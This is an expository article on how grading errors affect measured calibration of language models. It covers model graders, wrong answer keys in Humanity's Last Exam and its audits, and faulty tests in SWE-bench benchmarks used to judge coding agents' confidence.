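They are more concerned about using the same language model to calculate confidence and to grade the answers, because any misconception would affect both. They expect the effect to be limited because such grading errors are fairly rare. Different models can share mistakes too, so Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's error rates separately for each model it grades, using answers whose correctness is known.

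## A language model as the grader

ROUGE compares words, so it rejects many correct answers that are phrased differently from the reference. A model grader can recognise such answers as correct, so it makes fewer of these errors. Some of its remaining errors depend on the answering model's confidence, and these can distort a calibration curve.

### How a model grader works

The grader is usually a different model from the one being tested. It receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and returns a verdict, normally "correct" or "incorrect".

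*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) splits grading into two steps. One prompt extracts the final answer and the stated confidence from the response, and records "ABSTAIN" if the model declined to answer. A second prompt compares the extracted answer with the reference and accepts a short answer only if it means the same thing "without requiring extra assumptions".

Model graders spread quickly. Ielanskyi and colleagues list the correctness measures used in 14 studies of uncertainty in generated text. The five that used a model grader all date from 2024, while the studies from 2020 to 2023 used word overlap, embedding similarity or human graders. Model graders are also cheap. Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 to grade an answer twice, or $8 for 10,000 answers.

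### Agreement with people

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with other automated measures of hallucination on five sets of human-labelled responses. GPT-4's weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for both verdicts, averaged 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, averaged 0.67. It beat GPT-4 on two of the three sets from a dialogue benchmark but did no better than guessing on the two sets from another benchmark.

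This result is based on human labels from two existing collections of responses. It does not cover the answers the researchers generated with the study's 37 language models, because they had no human labels for those answers. GPT-4 also did worst, at 0.66, on the question-and-answer set, which is the closest to a typical calibration study.

Later studies with newer graders found much better agreement when the grader had a reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, took questions from two exam-style benchmarks, removed the answer options and had people grade the responses of four leading models. The best model graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The human graders also used the reference answers, so the study tests whether model graders can match a response to a reference,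 not whether the reference is right.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, wrote 755 questions about solar cells and computed the answers from a database of 45,441 devices, so they did not need human graders. Six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 responses. When given the computed answer and a rule for rounding, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 99.4% of the responses correctly.

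Model graders can also work as hallucination detectors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that a basic model grader was competitive with specialised detectors on benchmarks including their own carefully annotated set. However, all the detectors left ample room for improvement.

### Assertive and hedged wording

Some graders reject correct answers because the wording is hedged, as the earlier figures for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B showed, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also tested the larger Llama-3-70B. When 84% of answers are correct, that model's acceptance rates imply a measured accuracy of 84% with assertive wording and 81% with hedged wording, a far smaller gap than Llama-3-8B's. Better prompts reduced the effect but did not remove it.

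This error depends on confidence whenever a model hedges the answers it is unsure of. As in the earlier example of tentative and assertive answers, the error makes the curve look steeper than it is, which can hide overconfidence in high-confidence answers. Extracting the final answer before grading should help, because the grader then doesn't receive phrases like "I'm not sure".

### Grading without a reference answer

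Some evaluations have no reference answers, so the grader has to judge the response directly. Han and colleagues measured what this costs by giving the same graders different material:

| Grader | Material besides question and response | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 99.4% |
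| | Retrieved evidence | 8.9% | 33.2% | 86.1% |
| | None | 11.1% | 30.7% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 88.4% |
| | Retrieved evidence | 30.1% | 40.9% | 67.7% |
| | None | 45.7% | 41.1% | 55.2% |

Only 20.4% of the responses were correct, so a grader that rejected all of them would have agreed with the truth 79.6% of the time, just 5.3 percentage points below the 84.9%. Retrieved evidence hardly helped Claude, probably because many questions required a median or a trend across hundreds of papers and the grader received at most eight passages.

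At Claude's rates when grading without a reference, a group of answers that is 80% correct would have a measured accuracy of 58%, so a well-calibrated model would look overconfident by 22 percentage points. But the rates varied by system. Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried the database, compared with 6% to 11% for systems that only retrieved text. It put the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%.

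Chandak and colleagues found that false accepts made up more than 80% of the errors when two leading models graded without a reference. False accepts are probably concentrated among high-confidence answers, because a wrong answer that looks plausible to the grader is likely to have looked plausible to the model that wrote it. They would then make that model appear less overconfident than it is. Neither study recorded confidence, so this remains a prediction.

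### Graders from the same family

A grader might favour answers from its own family of models, or share their mistakes. In the solar-cell study, Qwen3-14B graded its own answers. Without a reference answer, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers from the system that relied on the model's own knowledge, without retrieval. It ranked that system first of the six, although the system had the lowest true accuracy, 4.2%. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the same wrong answers.

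These results fit the idea of shared mistakes, but they could also mean that small models are poor graders. The study did not include a small grader from another family, which would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

Other evidence suggests that sharing a model family with the model being graded affects a grader's judgments less than one might expect. Chandak and colleagues found no sign of self-preference when graders had a reference answer. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a Gemma 4 grader without a reference answer accepted 74.6% of correct biology answers from Gemma 3 and 97.5% of those from Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, had almost the same rates (74.6% and 98.8%).

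A grader that shares a model's misconception may mark a wrong answer correct. Such errors would mostly raise the high-confidence end of the calibration curve. A reference answer should prevent most of them, because the grader can compare the two answers instead of relying on its own knowledge.

### Refusals and partly correct answers

Some responses don't fit a choice between correct and wrong. *SanSi* (2026) uses four verdicts: correct, partial, hedged (several candidate answers, one of them right) and wrong. It counts only "correct" as right. Feng and colleagues' own grader, FactForm, gives a response with several candidates 0.25 and can give a partial answer 0.6. Strict marking could make a model look overconfident if the model reports high confidence in a list of guesses because one of them is probably right.

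Refusals can change a calibration result even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gives those refusals zero confidence. It answers the other 80 with 70% confidence and gets 40 of them right.

| Treatment of refusals | ECE |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.20 |
| Count them as wrong | 0.16 |
| Count them as correct, because they contain no false statement | 0.36 |

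Kulkarni and colleagues found this problem with Gemma models, which often declined to answer. The refusals scored poorly on embedding similarity but well when GPT-4 graded them, so the two measures often supported opposite conclusions about hallucination.

Feng and colleagues excluded 32 refusals when they calculated the Brier difference of 0.017 in their repeat study. Counting the refusals as failures raised the difference to 0.051 and made it statistically significant (95% interval 0.010 to 0.089).

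A refusal can also contain the right answer by accident. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five responses in which the model reported finding nothing relevant, then gave general advice that included the reference answer. The automated grader marked them correct, but the people who checked its work disagreed. If such responses have low confidence, counting them as correct makes the model look underconfident.

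Graders sometimes return "cannot judge" instead of a verdict. In Feng and colleagues' development tests, 79% to 89% of the answers that received this label were correct, so counting "cannot judge" as wrong would mostly reject correct answers.

### Recomputing calibration with different graders

Feng and colleagues extended their comparison of stated and adjusted confidence to other graders. The candidates were stated confidence, a constant and two standard adjustments, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which use marked answers to map each stated confidence to a new value. Each grader's marks then determined which of the four had the lowest Brier score:

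| Source of the marks | Best score on 193 pilot answers | Best score on 144 new answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Stated confidence | Stated confidence |
| Exact match | Isotonic | Isotonic |
| Model grader, yes or no | Stated confidence | Isotonic |
| Model grader, five-point scale | Stated confidence | Isotonic |
| FactForm | Stated confidence | Stated confidence |

Replacing exact match with a model grader corrected the choice on the first set but not on the second, because the reference lists had gaps. On 134 of the new answers, human graders ranked stated confidence above all three alternatives, and exact match reversed all three comparisons. Model graders given only the references corrected none of these reversals, but graders also given a sheet of facts corrected all three.

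The wrong choice on the new answers made little difference to the Brier score. FactForm looks up facts when the references don't settle whether an answer is correct. Its success on the first two sets is weak evidence because the researchers had used both to develop it. On a third set of 998 answers, FactForm and most of the other graders narrowly missed the best score.

*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 judgments that 13 models made about their own work. On average, confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct judgments than for incorrect ones. The gap was still only 0.008 in the cases where all three graders agreed, so disputed grades do not explain why confidence was so uninformative.

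The same restriction raised the study's main score, which combines accuracy and calibration, from 0.073 to 0.320, while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The score may have risen because questions on which three graders agree are probably easier, rather than because the grading was more accurate. The three graders could also agree on a wrong grade.

### What 95% agreement can hide

The following grader agrees with the truth on 950 of 1,000 answers. All 50 of its errors are false accepts in the high-confidence group:

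| Confidence | Answers | Truly correct | Marked correct | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 400 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 200 | 130 | 180 | 65% | 90% |

The model is overconfident by 25 points on its 200 high-confidence answers, the group that matters most, even though it looks perfectly calibrated. A company that published those answers without review would expect 20 errors and get 70. Cohen's kappa would not reveal the problem either, because it is 0.90 here, slightly higher than the agreement between Ilia and Aziz's two human graders on trivia questions.

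If the 50 false accepts were spread evenly over all the wrong answers, only about seven would fall in the high-confidence group. Its measured accuracy would be 69%, and the overconfidence would be obvious. A human check therefore has to report error rates separately for each level of confidence.

Feng and colleagues showed that the location of errors also matters for real graders. Grades from a five-point grader led to the wrong choice of confidence score for one model's trivia answers in every run. They then shuffled the grades separately among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones, which moved the errors but kept the error rates the same. The wrong choice recurred in only 8.2% of the shuffles.

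### Why comparing two models is more fragile

It might seem that a grader's errors cancel out when it marks two models. They partly do if its error rates are the same for both. With the earlier symbols, where a proxy accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and *b* of correct ones, two models with true accuracies $m_1$ and $m_2$ have:

$$\text{measured difference} = (b-a)(m_1 - m_2)$$

The difference shrinks, but its sign is right as long as *b* is larger than *a*. If the grader's rates differ between models, the equation no longer holds and the sign can reverse.

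*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports such a reversal on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The graders received each model's reasoning without its final choice or a reference answer:

| Source of the marks | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% | 78.2% | −11.5 points |

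Both graders scored the wrong model higher, mainly because they rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but almost none of Qwen's. Both 95% intervals for the difference between the models excluded zero. Adjusting both models' results with error rates measured only on Qwen increased the error, widening the difference under Mistral Large's grading to −33.0 points.

A comparison of calibration would be wrong in the same way. If both models had an average confidence of 74%, Gemma 3 would actually be underconfident by 2.6 points and Qwen overconfident by 2.2. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma 3 would appear overconfident by 4.1 points and Qwen underconfident by 8.6.

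A comparison between two models can also be right by luck. When Mistral Large graded answers to law questions, the measured difference in accuracy was 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. But the measured accuracies were 72.3% and 69.8%, when the true ones were 33.4% and 30.8%. Those grades would rank the two models correctly by accuracy, but any calibration curve drawn from them would be badly wrong.

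Differences in wording can also bias a comparison. In the 2024 experiments on hedging, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's responses, the figure fell to 22.8%. A grader could therefore rank a model whose responses express uncertainty below a less accurate model.

### Are grading errors now too rare to matter?

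Defenders of model graders can reply that much of this evidence comes from old models or from graders without a reference, and that errors are now rare on short factual questions. This is true under certain conditions. In one study, Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference accepted 0.1% of wrong answers, rejected 2.3% of correct ones, and ranked all six systems correctly. Errors this rare could change the study's ECE by at most 0.006.

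But the grader has to be good enough for the task. Chandak and colleagues found that even a model with 1.7 billion parameters could match mathematical answers to a reference almost perfectly. On the solar-cell questions, which include lists, medians and trends, Qwen3-14B misgraded 11.6% of responses even when given the reference.

The question also needs a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only such questions, which removed more than half of their data. Open-ended work is much harder to grade. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven current models marked student projects out of 100. Their average marks were lower than the teaching assistants' by 6.3 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 48.1 points (GPT-6 Sol). The teaching assistants' marks are not ground truth, but the models' marks differ too much from each other for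 all of them to be right.

Finally, the reference has to be complete, current and correct. When it is, simple matching is difficult to improve on. In Feng and colleagues' pilot, a yes-or-no grader given only the references had a lower error than FactForm (0.046 against 0.069). But EVOUNA, a public collection of graded answers to factual questions, has many gaps, and Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers it marks wrong are factually correct. The 2024 study of hedging took its labels from EVOUNA, so the study's graders may have been right to accept some of the answers labelled wrong.

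A grader that follows an incomplete reference rejects correct answers, which makes a model look more overconfident than it is. In a larger set of 624 answers, the yes-or-no grader wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because of incomplete references. A computed answer key can also contain errors. Six of the 755 solar-cell answers relied on suspiciously high efficiency records, most of them from papers on cells for indoor or dim light. Removing those six questions barely changed the results.

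## Wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

Like an incomplete reference, a wrong answer key makes a grader reject correct answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) uses its benchmark of difficult academic questions to argue that leading language models are badly calibrated, but reviewers later found errors in many of the benchmark's questions and keys.

### The original claim

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from questions submitted by nearly 1,000 specialists. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which they wrote with the contributors, describes the public set of 2,500 questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest have a short exact answer.

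The model under test explains its reasoning, answers and states its confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, so it cannot correct a wrong key.

The benchmark's calibration measure is the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy than ECE does. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, the original preprint, reported errors above 70 points for every model they tested. The published paper added newer models:

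| Model | Used to select the questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50 |

The organisers concluded that models often give wrong answers with high confidence instead of recognising that a question is beyond them.

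These figures may be inflated because o3-mini, when grading, records 100% confidence for any response that gives no confidence. A response that breaks off before reaching an answer therefore counts as an error made with 100% confidence. It is unclear how often this happened.

### A confident correct answer becomes a confident error

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong key from computer science. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The chance of accepting a token is the target model's probability for it divided by the draft model's, capped at 1. Identical models give each token the same probability, so the ratio is always 1 and the correct answer is exactly 1.

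The answer in the original key was a rate below 1, because the two jobs use different calculations on the graphics processor and produce slightly different numbers. A model that answered "exactly 1" with 95% confidence would have been right about the algorithm but scored as confidently wrong.

To see what such keys do to a calibration curve, take a perfectly calibrated model and suppose that 20% of the keys are wrong at every confidence level. Suppose also that its wrong answers never happen to match a wrong key. For every 100 answers:

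| Confidence | Truly correct | Marked correct | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 2 points |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 points |
| 90% | 90 | 72 | 18 points |

Wrong answer keys distort the results most at high confidence, where the model has the most correct answers that can be marked wrong. If the three groups are the same size, the root-mean-square error is 12 points instead of zero. This distortion is serious, but far smaller than the errors of 70 to 89 points in the original claim.

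### Why selecting hard questions selects wrong keys

Before a question reached human reviewers, the organisers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered it correctly, because that might have been a lucky guess.

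"Failed" meant that the model's answer differed from the contributor's key. An easy question with a wrong key could therefore pass as a hard one. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong keys, and the models miss 95% of those but only 20% of the sound ones:

| Key | Submitted | Models miss | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 95% | 475 |
| Sound | 9,500 | 20% | 1,900 |
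| Total | 10,000 | | 2,375 |

Wrong keys now make up 475 of 2,375 accepted questions, or 20%, four times their original share. In general, if *w* is the share of submissions with wrong keys, and models miss a share *u* of those and *s* of the sound ones, then:

$$\text{share of accepted questions with wrong keys} = \frac{wu}{wu + (1-w)s}$$

Better models make the problem worse. If they missed only 5% of the sound questions, half of the accepted questions would have wrong keys.

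The real filter was about as selective as this example. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them (roughly 19%) produced questions that the models failed. The share of wrong keys among the submissions is unknown. Human review should have removed some of them, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Contributors also competed for $500,000 in prizes and could become co-authors if the organisers accepted a question, which rewarded them for questions where the models' answers did not match the key.

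The filter distorts measured calibration even when every key is right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 submitted questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but the filter removes those 800 questions and keeps the 200 it missed. If it gives the same answers to those 200, it will have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy.

This probably raised the calibration errors of the four models in the earlier table that helped to select the questions, which were 83 to 89 points, compared with 50 to 75 for the others. However, most of the others are newer and may simply be better calibrated. The organisers acknowledge that low accuracy is partly by design, but argue that a model should recognise its uncertainty on such questions. A model can do so only if something about a question, such as an obscure subject, shows that it is unusually hard.

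### What the audits counted

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. According to Ríos's *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025), the company used its literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The verdict on the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong or misleading answers at 29%.

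Scale AI had finalised the benchmark in April 2025, after offering rewards for error reports, so that effort had apparently missed many problems. The organisers then commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and arrived at about 18%. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted:

| Review | Questions | What counted as a problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
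| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement remains after several experts review the question and its author replies | 18% |
| Organisers | Sample of the whole benchmark | Auditors dispute the question or answer after discussion with its author | 15.4% |

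*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives three reasons for the stricter standard. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which published research may not cover. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, so evidence against the official answer does not show that another option is better.

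These are fair objections to treating 29% as the share of wrong keys. But the stricter standard could also miss errors. Contributors helped settle disputes about their own questions, and an answer that rests on unpublished experience is hard for others to refute.

To audit the whole benchmark, the organisers recruited students from leading US universities to fully solve a sample of questions. They removed or revised questions with faults of the kinds found in the first audit, then audited a new sample. Each sample contained 200 questions according to the published paper, but 300 according to the preprint.

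The original claim that the early models were badly calibrated still holds if 15.4% of answers were misgraded. By the earlier bound, that much misgrading can change root-mean-square error by at most 39 points, the square root of 0.154. GPT-4o's error would still be at least 50 points and DeepSeek R1's at least 34. GPT-5's could be as low as 11, so the bound is little help in judging whether GPT-5 was badly calibrated.

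### Repairing the questions and keys

Zhai and colleagues, a team at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the contributor's explanation. Several leading models also attempted each question, with eight samples, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then decided which questions to keep unchanged, and 668 (27%) passed.

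In the second stage, two independent expert teams proposed repairs, models suggested others, and internal experts chose or combined them. The repairs had to preserve what each question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) stayed uncertain, for example because the experts disagreed or nobody available had the necessary knowledge.

Some revised questions had faults only in the explanation, which does not affect scoring, and others had faulty notation, so these figures do not mean that 73% of the keys were wrong. Among questions that failed the first stage, reviewers judged 38% of the answers invalid in biology and medicine and 37% in mathematics. They could not decide on most of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities.

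The researchers tested recent models on the text-only questions before and after revision. Their "revised" results cover only questions where the wording or the key had changed:

| Model | Accuracy, full set | Calibration error, full set | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
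| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55 → 46 | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66 → 57 | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79 → 44 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

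(Qwen's two original accuracies are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which may be a copying error. The paper's text also gives slightly different accuracy gains for several models.)

For most models, the accuracy gain on the full set is about 26% of the gain on the revised questions. This suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had their wording or answer key changed, and that the full set still includes the uncertain questions.

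### Did calibration improve, or only accuracy?

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the revised benchmark measures calibration more faithfully. The table alone cannot establish this, because accuracy also rose, and higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence stays the same. For example, a model that always states 80% confidence has an error of 50 points on a test where it gets 30% right and 35 points on one where it gets 45% right, even though it is no better at recognising its mistakes.

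On the full set, average confidence barely changed, and the drop in each model's calibration error was within 1.5 points of its gain in accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose 10 points and its calibration error fell 9. So the lower calibration errors are only as trustworthy as the higher accuracies.

If the revision only replaced wrong keys, the models had been right all along and the lower error is a real correction. But the researchers also rewrote questions, which may have made them easier. The models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on questions whose wording was repaired. Zhai and colleagues treat this as evidence that the repairs worked. The rise suggests that the questions became clearer, but it isn't evidence that the new keys are right.

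Using models to find faults could also have biased the results. Models' answers can expose a wrong key only if they differ from it, so the process would find more wrongly rejected answers than wrongly accepted ones, and these corrections would raise accuracy too far. Experts reviewed every question and made the final decisions, which should limit this bias. Qwen's gain was also no larger than other models', so there is no sign that the Alibaba team's repairs favoured its own model.

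After revision, the revised questions were easier than the rest for every model. If they make up 26% of the set, Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, compared with about 24% of the other questions. The filter could explain this gap even if the revisions were sound, because it admitted questions with correct keys only if they were hard, but could admit easy questions if their keys were wrong. Clearer wording, repairs that followed the models' answers, and wrong keys among the uncertain questions could all have the same effect.

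Some of these decisions are hard. The new key for the speculative decoding question is right about the algorithm, but a contributor who had measured acceptance rates on real hardware might still defend the old one.

The released data record changes to a question's wording separately from changes to its answer key. Researchers could therefore run a cleaner test by regrading the models' original answers to the questions where only the key changed. Any change in calibration error would then come from the keys alone.

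### What survives of the original claim

Models were still far from calibrated after the revision. Their calibration errors were 32 to 63 points on the full set and 27 to 47 points on the revised questions, which exclude the uncertain ones. Most of the possible biases in the revision would make the revised errors too small, so wrong keys are unlikely to explain the remaining miscalibration.

Root-mean-square error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but all seven models were fairly clearly overconfident, because their error fell when their accuracy rose and their confidence stayed the same. If they had been underconfident, the same change would have increased the error.

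The finding that models are overconfident on HLE therefore holds, but the overconfidence is smaller than first measured. After revision, the calibration error fell by up to about a fifth on the full set and by between 39% and 60% on the revised questions. The broader claim that models fail to recognise the limits of their knowledge needs other evidence, because HLE began as a collection of questions that models had failed.

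The order of the seven models by calibration error also hardly changed after the revision. Accuracy confounds many of these comparisons, since the less accurate of two equally confident models will have a larger error. But Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same accuracy, and Gemini's error was 16 points higher before the revision and 17 points higher after it. That difference must come mainly from how the two models state their confidence.

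### Higher scores and cleaner versions

Scores on HLE have risen sharply since these studies. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

Wrong keys affect scores more when a model is more accurate. If 15.4% of keys are wrong, a model that truly gets 3% of answers right loses about half a point of accuracy. A model that gets 90% right, with 90% confidence, would score about 76% and look overconfident by 14 points. The early models gave few correct answers that could be marked wrong, but faulty keys could account for much of the apparent overconfidence of the best current models.

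Several cleaner versions now exist. After its audit, FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a small set of vetted questions. The organisers maintain HLE-Rolling, which Scale Labs describes as a cleaned version with harder questions in place of some easy ones. If "easy" means that models match the key, replacing easy questions could bring back the original problem, because questions with wrong keys would again be more likely to stay.

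The organisers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools and with the official prompts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in the company's October 2026 results, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. That score is not directly comparable with the company's older HLE results because 272 of the new questions include images, whereas the older results covered 2,158 text-only questions.

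Artificial Analysis still asks each model for its confidence on HLE-Diamond, but reports only accuracy. If researchers had the confidences, they could repeat the original calibration test on cleaner questions. They would still need to compare models with similar accuracy and measure how many wrong answer keys remain.

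## Software tests and coding agents' judgement of their own work

Faulty software tests can make coding agents look more overconfident than they are, as wrong answer keys did for models on Humanity's Last Exam. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to produce a patch, which is a proposed change to a program. A benchmark grades the patch by running tests that the agent has not seen, and counts it as correct if it passes them all.

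SWE-bench, on which many of these benchmarks are modelled, takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects. Each task pairs a description of a problem with the tests the project's developers used when they fixed it. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The others check that the patch has not broken anything else. Because the developers wrote the tests for their own patch, a different patch that solves the same problem may fail them.

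### Asking agents whether they will succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench whose tasks require changes to 107 lines of code on average. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success at several points.

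Before the work began, the second agent saw the task description and could read the project's code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards it reviewed the finished patch, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt to look for bugs first. It could not run the tests at any stage. The table gives the average estimates, some of them worked out from the reported overconfidence:

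| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate at 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate at 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Estimate at 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Patches that passed the tests | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After finishing the work, the agents overestimated their success rates by 38, 55 and 34 percentage points. Kaddour and colleagues measure these gaps against the test pass rate, which they call the "true" success rate, so the gaps are only as reliable as the tests.

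Some of the overconfidence clearly came from poor review. In one OpenLibrary task, a patch meant to fix a search identifier failed. The standard reviewer had seen a plausible one-line addition and given it 85%. The reviewer that looked for bugs had noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and had given the patch 25%.

The abstract states that all the results show overconfidence, but Claude's average estimate at 75% of the steps was 10 points below its pass rate. The fall in confidence during the work also differs from what Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do large language models know what they are capable of?* All the models they tested were overconfident, and several of the leading ones became more so as they progressed through multi-step tasks.

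### What audits of the tests found

Reviewers had already found serious faults in an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

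In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

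The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model often failed, and choosing tasks this way favours faulty ones, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. Even so, the faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also found that some of the tasks and solutions were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them recalled a parameter from the software's release history that the task did not state. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

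In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as potentially broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

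The faults fell into four main types, which affect the marks in different directions:

| Fault | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The tests require details that the description does not specify | Rejects a sound patch |
| The description omits a requirement that the tests check | Rejects a sound patch |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Rejects a sound patch |
| The tests check too little of the requested feature | Accepts a bad patch |

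The last type was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Subtracting these shares leaves about 25% and 23% of tasks, respectively, in which the main fault would cause sound patches to be rejected, so the two reviews agreed closely on that figure.

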